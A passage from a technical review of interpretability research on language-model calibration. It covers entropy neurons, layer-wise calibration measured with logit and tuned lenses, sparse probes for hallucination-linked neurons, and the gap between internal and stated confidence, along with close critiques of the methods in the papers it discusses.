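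### Entropy neurons after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

If a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning can weaken entropy neurons, instruction tuning might do so too, which could explain why tuned models are often overconfident. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of answers and raised stated confidence in every model and benchmark tested, without matching gains in accuracy. For example, a Llama model answered 82.2% of a set of school science questions correctly both before and after tuning, but became more confident.

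Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether entropy neurons explain why base and tuned models differ in confidence. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, including versions fine-tuned only on example responses. In each model's last layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest weight norms and selected the ten with the lowest logit variance. In five comparisons between a base model and a tuned version, the two models shared eight to ten of these neurons. A score that combined norm and logit variance differed by less than 1% in four comparisons and by about 2% in the Llama 2 pair. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence.

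Comparing weights is not enough to support this conclusion. The LayerNorm experiment is a counterexample, because the same three neurons kept their characteristic weights in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium but had a large effect in one, a smaller effect in another and none in the third. Instruction tuning could also change the earlier layers that activate these neurons, or the typical length of the residual stream, without changing the neurons' own weights. The overlap does show that tuning does not replace the neurons with others.

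Kuleshova and colleagues showed through ablations that low-variance neurons can still raise entropy in instruction-tuned models. They did not run the same test on the corresponding base models, so it is unknown whether tuning weakened or strengthened the neurons.

Even less is known about reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during training, and that the fall came mainly from examples with high rewards. Weaker entropy neurons could explain this if they had been most active on those examples, but so could many other changes in the network. No published experiment appears to have ablated the same entropy neurons before and after reinforcement learning.

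## Calibration measured layer by layer

Disabling entropy neurons explained only part of the overconfidence in GPT-2 without LayerNorm, so earlier layers may also contribute to calibration. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for this contribution by measuring calibration after every layer of four open models. They concluded that calibration is spread over the upper layers, but in the one case with detailed numbers, most of the improvement came in the last layer.

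### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final steps early. If xₗ is the residual stream after layer l, the early prediction is

pₗ = softmax(U · LN(xₗ))

where LN is the final LayerNorm and U is the unembedding matrix. After the last layer, this is the model's actual output. After an earlier layer, it is the output the model would give if all the remaining layers added nothing.

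The questions came from MMLU, with about 14,000 in four subject groups. Each prompt lists four answers and ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be A, B, C or D. At every layer, the researchers took the most likely answer, used its probability as the confidence, and checked whether the answer was correct. They then computed the ECE and the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the gap in the worst bin:

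MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A single bin with few predictions can make the MCE large. On science questions, for example, the final output of Llama-2-7B had an ECE of 0.025 but an MCE of 0.21.

### Calibration error falls after accuracy has settled

All four models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In each, accuracy rose to about its final level several layers before the end. Calibration error then increased for a few layers before falling. Joshi and colleagues call the fall a "confidence correction phase".

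| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy settles | ECE rises | ECE falls | Final ECE, by subject group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 | 0.026–0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 | 0.016–0.028 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 | 0.026–0.077 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 | 0.025–0.077 |

The separation is clearest in Llama-3-8B, where accuracy settled eight layers before the ECE began to rise. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy and ECE rose together. The final ECE values are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives two for Phi-2 on humanities questions, 0.035 and 0.085, without explaining the difference.

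For Phi-2 on science questions, Joshi and colleagues published the figures for each of the last 12 layers. The table shows seven of them.

| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.215 | 0.963 | 0.748 | 0.784 |
| 24 | 0.398 | 0.744 | 0.346 | 0.471 |
| 26 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 0.289 | 0.432 |
| 28 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 0.330 | 0.522 |
| 29 | 0.439 | 0.716 | 0.277 | 0.420 |
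| 30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| 31 | 0.446 | 0.504 | 0.059 | 0.110 |

The rise before the correction is small, from 0.289 to 0.330, and interrupts a much larger decline. About 60% of the fall after layer 28 happens in layer 31. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in the last layer of this model, so these figures fit a correction made in the last layer at least as well as one distributed across layers. Last-layer neurons cannot explain the fall from 0.330 to 0.224 over layers 29 and 30.

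The pattern was much less clear on four other tests, which covered grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions. In Phi-2, accuracy on these tests improved gradually until about layer 28, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate changes in calibration from changes in accuracy.

### What an early readout can mistake for overconfidence

At layer 22, the Phi-2 readout has 96% confidence but 21% accuracy, slightly below chance. Accuracy is almost identical at layers 20, 21 and 22, which suggests that the readout gives the same letter for nearly every question. The residual stream probably does not yet hold an answer in a form that the final LayerNorm and U can decode, so it would be misleading to call the readout overconfident about science.

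The same problem may affect the later layers. Pretraining adjusts the model's final output to match the next token but does not adjust the early readouts in this way, so there is no reason to expect them to be calibrated. Suppose layer 30 represents the difference between two answers on a larger scale than U is fitted to, and layer 31 reduces it to that scale. The readout's confidence would fall even if the model's information about the answer stayed the same.

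*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. It found that the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, meaning it systematically favoured different tokens from the final output. It also found that the statistical structure of the residual stream often changes sharply at the final layer, which is where Phi-2's ECE falls most.

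The tuned lens reduces this bias by training a separate linear map for each layer, which converts the residual stream into a prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. It still isn't a neutral measure of calibration, because training the map to match a well-calibrated output also rewards less confident predictions when a layer contains too little information. The lens could therefore hide a real overconfident phase. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns that the learned maps can hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output.

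The choice of lens can change the result considerably. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common tokens dominate the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens but are a minority under the logit lens. Repeating the Phi-2 measurements with both lenses would show how much of the correction phase depends on the choice of lens.

Measured confidence also depends on the set of tokens over which the probabilities are calculated. Suppose a layer gives A a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.05 each, and all other tokens together 0.55. The confidence in A is 0.30 over the whole vocabulary, but 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, over the four letters. A later layer that moved probability from the other tokens to the four letters would raise the first figure but could leave the second unchanged.

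Joshi and colleagues define confidence over the whole vocabulary in one part of their paper and over the answer letters in another. The early accuracy of just over 20% suggests that they used the letters, because a whole-vocabulary readout would often choose an ordinary word and be right far less often. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, compared both definitions on a task with two answer letters. At the final layer, the large effects they measured differed by at most about 0.05 between the definitions. This suggests that the choice matters little for the final output, but the comparison does not cover the middle layers, where they found that the top token was often an ordinary word.

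### Whether the correction responds to mistakes

Singh and colleagues also found the rise and fall in calibration error when instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judged whether news articles were real or fake. The pattern appeared in every model on all three datasets.

They then tested the models on articles that a language model had rewritten so that fake news imitated the style of reputable outlets (CNN and The New York Times) and real news imitated the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and the ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, accuracy fell from 0.87 to about 0.49. If the model was overconfident in every bin, the reported ECE implies that its average confidence was still about 0.82, only about 0.05 lower than before.

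If the late layers detected risky predictions and lowered confidence on them, they should have lowered it much more on these articles. The layers may instead make a roughly constant adjustment that suits ordinary inputs, or respond to signs of risk that the rewriting removes. Singh and colleagues observed the layers without intervening on them, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

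*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models and 12 datasets to track the probability of the final answer through the layers. This probability changed in largely the same way for certain and uncertain answers. Wrong answers tended to settle later than correct ones, but the correlation was mostly below 0.3.

Late layers can also appear to create overconfidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to factual answers from Mistral-7B. For wrong answers, the logit gap between the top candidates stayed near zero until the last 15% of layers, then grew to more than 4. These are roughly the layers in which Joshi and colleagues saw confidence fall. But Huang and colleagues analysed only answers with a final confidence of at least 95%, so their result does not contradict a fall in average confidence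 over all questions.

### Why truncating the unembedding matrix misses entropy neurons

Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the effective null space by removing the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of the singular values of Phi-2's unembedding matrix and repeating the readout at each layer. Accuracy hardly changed. The ECE moved up or down slightly, and the MCE somewhat more. They concluded that the null space plays a supporting role and that calibration also depends on other directions.

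This intervention cannot test the main account of entropy neurons. With the truncated matrix Û, the logits are

ẑ = Û · LN(x)

The LayerNorm scale is still calculated from the whole residual stream x, including what entropy neurons write into the null space, so a neuron that acts only through the scale keeps its full effect. The truncation removes only the small direct contribution of those directions to the logits, so Stolfo and colleagues' account also predicts that very little should change.

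A suitable test would remove the null-space component from x before LayerNorm, or ablate the entropy neurons, and then measure the ECE again. Joshi and colleagues did neither. Their results are compatible with the last-layer account but provide little evidence for or against it.

The analysis shows that the null space differs between models. The reported eigenvalues of the unembedding matrix range from below 10⁻¹⁰ to 3,060 in Phi-2, and from 4.52 to 11,100 in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B's matrix therefore amplifies some directions only weakly, but unlike Phi-2's, it maps none almost to zero.

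### A direction that lowers calibration error

Joshi and colleagues next looked for a direction in the residual stream that might carry out the correction. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes, scaled it to length 1 and averaged the three:

cᵢ = (Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁) / ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁‖

ĉ = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3

Here Aᵢ is the residual stream after layer i. An appendix instead describes finding the direction with linear probes, so the exact procedure is unclear. They then added a multiple η of this "calibration direction" to the residual stream of Phi-2 at layers from 22 onward:

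A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + ηĉ

ECE and MCE fell, while accuracy stayed about the same. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU groups and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The paper presents these results as curves and does not state the value of η or the size of the improvement.

Some improvement is to be expected from the way the direction is defined. The final residual stream is the one after layer 28 plus the changes made by layers 29, 30 and 31:

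A₃₁ = A₂₈ + (A₂₉ − A₂₈) + (A₃₀ − A₂₉) + (A₃₁ − A₃₀)

Adding the average direction of those changes to A₂₈ moves it toward A₃₁, which has a much lower ECE. The average includes everything the last layers typically add, such as a preference for certain tokens, as well as what adjusts confidence.

Even an unrelated direction might improve calibration at layer 28 on science questions, where average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.33 and almost anything that flattens the distribution will help. Adding a random vector at right angles to the residual stream and three-quarters as long raises the LayerNorm scale by a factor of √(1 + 0.75²), or 1.25, which reduces the existing differences between logits by a fifth. The missing value of η matters because this effect would be negligible if η were much smaller.

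Joshi and colleagues do not report comparing the direction with random directions of the same length, subtracting it instead of adding it, or comparing it with a fitted temperature at each layer. They found that ĉ was spread over all the singular directions of the unembedding matrix and not concentrated in the null space, which they take as a sign of a mechanism distinct from entropy neurons. But an average of everything that three layers write would probably be spread out anyway.

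Similar directions gave no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, although all three models show the correction phase. The direction therefore cannot explain that phase in general.

Even in Phi-2, adding a vector shows only that the vector can improve calibration. To show that the model uses it, the researchers would have to remove the component along ĉ from what layers 29 to 31 add to the residual stream and find that the final ECE rises. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction encoding whether an answer was accurate was nearly orthogonal to the one controlling the confidence the model stated in words. A direction can therefore contain good information about accuracy without determining the model's stated confidence.

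### Other languages and the final layer

If the last layers correct confidence, the final output should be better calibrated than the layers just before it. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in English but not in most other languages. They tested eight model families on a version of MMLU in 15 languages. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the final ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages. In English, ECE generally fell with depth and was lowest at the last layer. In most other languages, it was lowest a few layers earlier, from layer 24 onward.

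Joshi and colleagues measured confidence at each layer as the probability of that layer's own top answer. Zhou and colleagues instead used the probability that each earlier layer assigned to the model's final answer. If layer 24 gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.2, but the model finally answers B, the confidence at layer 24 is 0.7 by the first measure and 0.2 by the second. This difference may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues saw no overconfident phase in English.

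The second measure can also produce a minimum before the last layer in any overconfident model. Accuracy is the same at every layer because the answer is fixed, while confidence in that answer tends to grow with depth. If confidence ends too high, it must have passed the right average level at an earlier layer. AUROC can test whether an earlier layer contains a better signal by measuring whether its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones better. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with Aya, a multilingual model, averaged over all 15 languages. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve to validation data to convert confidence into expected accuracy.

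| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Final layer with isotonic regression | 0.202 | 0.63 | 0.092 | 0.68 |
| Best single earlier layer | 0.143 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.67 |
| Average of layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |

In Llama, the earlier layer has both a lower ECE and a higher AUROC, so the improvement is more than a change in the scale of the confidence scores. In Aya, AUROC is slightly lower at the earlier layer, and correcting the final layer's confidence works better than switching layers. Aya's final layer therefore seems to rank answers roughly correctly but to give them all confidence scores that are too high.

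The Llama result also has an inconsistency in how confidence was calculated. Zhou and colleagues describe confidence as the largest of four answer probabilities that sum to 1, so it can't be below 0.25, but they report averages of 0.232 for Chinese and 0.240 for Japanese. The probabilities must have included other tokens, as their formula for the layers does. In these languages, the final layer may give much of its probability to tokens other than the plain answer letters, which would make the model look underconfident and could also distort the AUROC. Recalculating every layer over the four letters alone would show how much of the advantage remains.

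On questions without answer options, the advantage was larger for mathematics problems than for open-ended factual questions. Using a single layer chosen on validation data reduced the average non-English ECE from 0.384 to 0.251 on the mathematics problems, but only from 0.257 to 0.240 on the factual questions. English ECE on the mathematics problems rose from 0.148 to 0.176.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layer adapts the output to English at the expense of other languages. Entropy neurons could contribute to this effect if the model learned when to activate them mainly from English text, but the study contains no ablations. Ablating these neurons and comparing the effects on English and non-English questions would test this.

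## Neurons and features chosen because they predict errors

Researchers identified the entropy neurons in GPT-2 by their weights and only later studied when they activate. Researchers who study hallucinations, here meaning plausible but false answers, usually start instead by looking for units whose activity predicts that an answer is wrong. They then change those units to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

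### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe, or simple classifier, gives each of a model's activations xⱼ a weight θⱼ and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only a few thousand answers, many different sets of weights fit about equally well. Sparse probing narrows the choice by adding a cost to the training loss:

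λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

An L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Researchers then treat the few neurons that keep a nonzero weight as the ones associated with errors.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers look for cleaner units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the one that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used in Gemma 2 2B. It converts an activation vector z into a longer list of numbers f, then rebuilds z from the list:

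f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty in the training loss keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction dⱼ, a column of W_dec. To ablate feature j, a researcher subtracts fⱼdⱼ from the rebuilt vector and runs the rest of the model on the result.

### Selecting the "H-neurons"

The best-known sparse probe for errors comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They asked models questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and drew ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they measured the length of its output relative to the whole MLP output,

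‖nᵢwᵢ‖ / ‖Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ‖

and averaged this over the tokens that contain the answer. A sparse probe then had to distinguish the tokens of false answers from everything else, including the other tokens in the same responses. Neurons with a positive weight became the H-neurons. They made up less than 0.04% of the neurons in each of six models.

The table shows how often the probe classified new answers correctly, with the result for the same number of random neurons in brackets.

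| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
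| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The H-neurons predict errors well, with one exception in Llama-3.1-8B. But the random neurons also beat the 50% expected from guessing in every TriviaQA test, so some information about errors is available almost anywhere in the network.

With these questions, the test doesn't establish what the neurons respond to. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure people and places than those it always gets right, so a neuron that responds to obscure names would pass the test. The selection also excludes every question that the model gets right only some of the time, where a calibrated model should show intermediate confidence.

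### Changing the selected neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance. This is how often a model accepted a false premise, followed misleading context, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose with the factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increases over-compliance by roughly 7 to 9 points.

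They reported a random-neuron control for detection but not for these interventions, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the H-neurons suppressed. The model therefore still works without these neurons partly because of how they were selected.

Later experiments directly measured the effect on factual errors and found little. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used a similar probe on six kinds of task, from legal questions to finding flaws in code. Zeroing the selected neurons in three models changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and tripling their activations changed it by even less. In a study of medical questions, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), intervening on the selected neurons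 changed the output by only 0.004 more than intervening on random ones (the confidence interval includes zero), and stronger interventions did not help.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and reported a causal effect. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 questions.

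| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Accuracy fell when Cavus and colleagues zeroed these neurons, and they interpret the result as confirming that the neurons have causal control. But zeroing neurons that promote hallucination should raise accuracy. It may have fallen because they kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas the original interventions used only those with positive weights. Their set may therefore include neurons that are active when the model is right.

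The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The p-values (below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) come from comparing zeroing the neurons with leaving them alone, not with zeroing random neurons. In MedGemma, the net change is only four or five of the 500 questions, too few to give a p-value of 0.026. The test must have pooled the five random seeds, whose results differ so little that they probably used the same questions. If so, the test counted repeated answers to one question as independent.

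None of these experiments shows whether the neurons affect confidence, because they recorded only the model's answers. Vaddi and Vaddi also used greedy decoding, which would completely hide the effect of a pure entropy neuron. Measuring the entropy of the answer tokens in the same interventions would settle whether the neurons affect confidence.

### Why a sparse probe picks arbitrarily among similar neurons

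Showing that a set of neurons predicts errors (detection) does not show that these neurons, and not others, carry or cause the behaviour (localization). A sparse probe can detect errors well without localizing the behaviour, because many neurons have similar activity.

Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation x, and the best prediction is 2x. The probe can reach it in several ways:

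| Weight on A | Weight on B | Prediction | L1 penalty, \|θ_A\| + \|θ_B\| | L2 penalty, θ_A² + θ_B² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2x | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2x | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2x | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so the data give no reason to choose A over B. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is smallest when the weight is shared equally.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are highly correlated, a small difference in how well they predict errors can determine which one a probe selects. Suppose a linear probe minimizes half the mean squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2, and activations and errors are scaled to a variance of 1. Neurons A and B correlate at 0.97 with each other. In one sample of questions, A correlates at 0.50 with errors and B at 0.48. The probe gives A a weight of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. After subtracting A's contribution,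 B's covariance with the errors is 0.48 − 0.97 × 0.30, or about 0.19. This is below the penalty of 0.2, so B gets no weight. In another sample, the two correlations with errors might be reversed, and the probe would select only B.

The two probes would detect errors about equally well. But if only B's output influences the answer, ablating the selected neuron would have an effect after the second run and none after the first.

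Cavus and colleagues tested for this problem in Gemma 3 4B. They checked whether each selected neuron correlated above 0.7 with any unselected one, repeated the selection on five random resamples of the data, and compared the selected neurons with the top neurons under an L2 penalty.

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also among the top neurons under L2 |
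|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute. The overlap between resamples is the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either, so two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. Cavus and colleagues did not report how many randomly chosen neurons have an equally close substitute. The correlations may therefore be a general property of the network, though the sparse probe's choice would be just as arbitrary in that case.

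Detection did replicate, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and slightly lower values in MedGemma. The claim that these results exceed the original ones is based on different quantities, because the original gains were measured in accuracy relative to random neurons and the new ones in AUROC relative to chance.

Error detection depends only loosely on particular neurons, as transfer between datasets shows. The neurons selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open detected errors on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.81. Transfer was much weaker across the more varied tasks of Vaddi and Vaddi, where the average AUROC fell from 0.78 on the probe's own task to 0.56 on the others. Some of the signal is therefore common to factual questions, but it is not a general indicator of error.

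### Features that predict correctness but barely affect it

An SAE might avoid arbitrary selection if it gathered the shared signal into one feature. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports a search for such features that found none with a notable effect. The researchers ablated, one at a time, 300 SAE features that were active often enough and correlated with whether the model's probabilities were too high or too low. The ECE changed by 0.0125 percentage points on average, and for half of the features the change was between −0.005 and +0.028 points.

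Steering with a combination of the 128 features that had seemed most useful lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised the ECE by 0.14. The MMLU test set had 2,800 questions, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.036 points. Differences this small between single features may be mostly noise, so the 128 chosen features may be no better than any others.

A probe that used the whole layer did much better. Miao and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict, for each answer option j, how far the model's probability pⱼ was from the ideal:

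rⱼ = 1 − pⱼ if option j is correct, and −pⱼ if it is not

They then added the predictions, shifted so that they sum to zero, to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probe's predictions are −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0. The corrected probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the second option becomes the answer, which temperature scaling could not achieve because it keeps the options in the same order.

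| Model, on MMLU | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.3% | 64.2% | 0.185 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 50.8% | 54.0% | 0.221 | 0.062 |

A fitted temperature might have removed much of the ECE, so the gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than the fall in ECE that the layer contains information missing from the output. The probe also improved accuracy on four tests it had not been trained on. But it was trained on thousands of questions with known answers, so it may have partly learned to solve the questions itself.

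Miao and colleagues call their method steering, but the formula changes the option probabilities outside the model, not the model's activations. The comparison with SAE features is therefore uneven, since the probe shows what an outside observer can read from the layer, while the ablations show what the model does without a feature. A closer comparison would remove from the residual stream everything the probe relies on and measure whether the model's own accuracy or calibration gets worse.

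### Three reasons why single units may do so little

The signal may be distributed, with many units each carrying a small, different part. If 35 independent features each correlate at 0.1 with correctness, each explains only 1% of its variance, but together they explain 35%. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports similar figures for GPT-2 Small, where no SAE feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. Depth may explain part of this gap, because the SAE came from layer 6 and the probes did best at layer 11.

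Redundancy would have a similar result, because if many units carry the same information, removing one leaves that information available in the others. The correlated neurons in Gemma 3 4B are consistent with redundancy.

The units may also have no influence on the answer. A feature for obscure place names would predict errors on geography questions even if no later layer used it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* shows such unused information in Gemma 3 27B. Probes could decode correctness at several token positions where interventions had no effect on the confidence the model stated.

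Ablating increasingly large groups of units could distinguish between these explanations. If the signal is distributed, the damage should grow steadily with the size of the group. If it is redundant, little should happen until few copies are left. If the units have no influence, removing all of them should do no more damage than removing random units. The failure of CORAL's feature groups doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the ranking used to form those groups was so uncertain.

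Clipping neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small showed that a single neuron can affect the model's output. But Stolfo and colleagues selected that neuron for how its weights act on the output, and a probe for errors might well have missed it.

### Confidence that a model states in words

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, but they may ask the model how sure it is and get an answer such as "90%". *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compares the internal direction that predicts accuracy with the one that predicts this stated confidence in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

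The researchers used one prompt to have the model solve a problem and another to have it rate its confidence without solving it. For each problem, they measured accuracy as the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. They then trained one linear probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict the stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test problems, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal in every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

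This alone does not prove that the signals are separate. In the two-neuron example, a probe that reads only A and a probe that reads only B have weights at right angles, yet their outputs always agree. The researchers therefore found ten directions for each quantity and removed each set from the activations in turn. The probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explained variance without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% without the confidence directions. The overlap is small but not zero.

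The relationship also depends on the prompt. The researchers subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The researchers suggest that signs of effort on hard problems get mistaken for confidence, but they did not test this.

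To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model states, they added a multiple α of it to the residual stream. At α = 1, the added vector was as long as the average activation vector in that layer. The table shows the average stated confidence on mathematics problems.

| Model | α = −0.75 | α = 0 | α = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
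| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

These additions are large, but general damage to the model would not easily explain why positive and negative additions have opposite effects. Directions from base models also shifted the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions.

Finally, the researchers used the accuracy probe to choose α separately for each question. This reduced the ECE of stated confidence on mathematics from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The result shows that the probe's estimates are good and that steering can set the stated confidence to a chosen value. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the accuracy direction. Printing the probe's estimate might reduce the ECE just as much.

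Other work also finds information about accuracy that models do not state. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), probes on forecasting models were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence p by giving it a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest at p = q. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Guo and colleagues infer from logit-lens readings that training mainly improved how late layers translate an existing signal into words, but they did not confirm this by intervening on those layers.

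### Why stated confidence is probably not the work of entropy neurons

No attention head receives the output of the last MLP, so entropy neurons in that MLP can affect a later statement about confidence only by changing which token the model generates.

An entropy neuron could still act at the position where the model writes the number. It would flatten the distribution and make the choice of number less predictable, whereas the steering direction moves the number up or down. Suppose the options "90", "60" and "30" have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Halving the logits lowers the average stated confidence from about 86 to 77 if the model samples, but "90" remains the most likely answer. If the logits were in the reverse order, the same change would raise the average from about 34 to 43.

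Experiments on Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also point to a separate computation. The model appears to assess its answer at the line break just after it, around layers 21 to 25. The position where the model writes the rating picks up this information around layers 30 to 35. Swapping the line-break activations between two questions moved the stated confidence for each toward that of the other. Interventions at the position that produces the first answer token had no effect. Several measures based on the answer tokens' probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the line-break activations.

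The two kinds of confidence may still share a source in earlier layers. The researchers present their work as addressing what produces the signals that entropy neurons act on, but they did not measure any entropy neurons. One way to look for a connection would be to swap the activations at the line break and record the entropy neurons at later positions.
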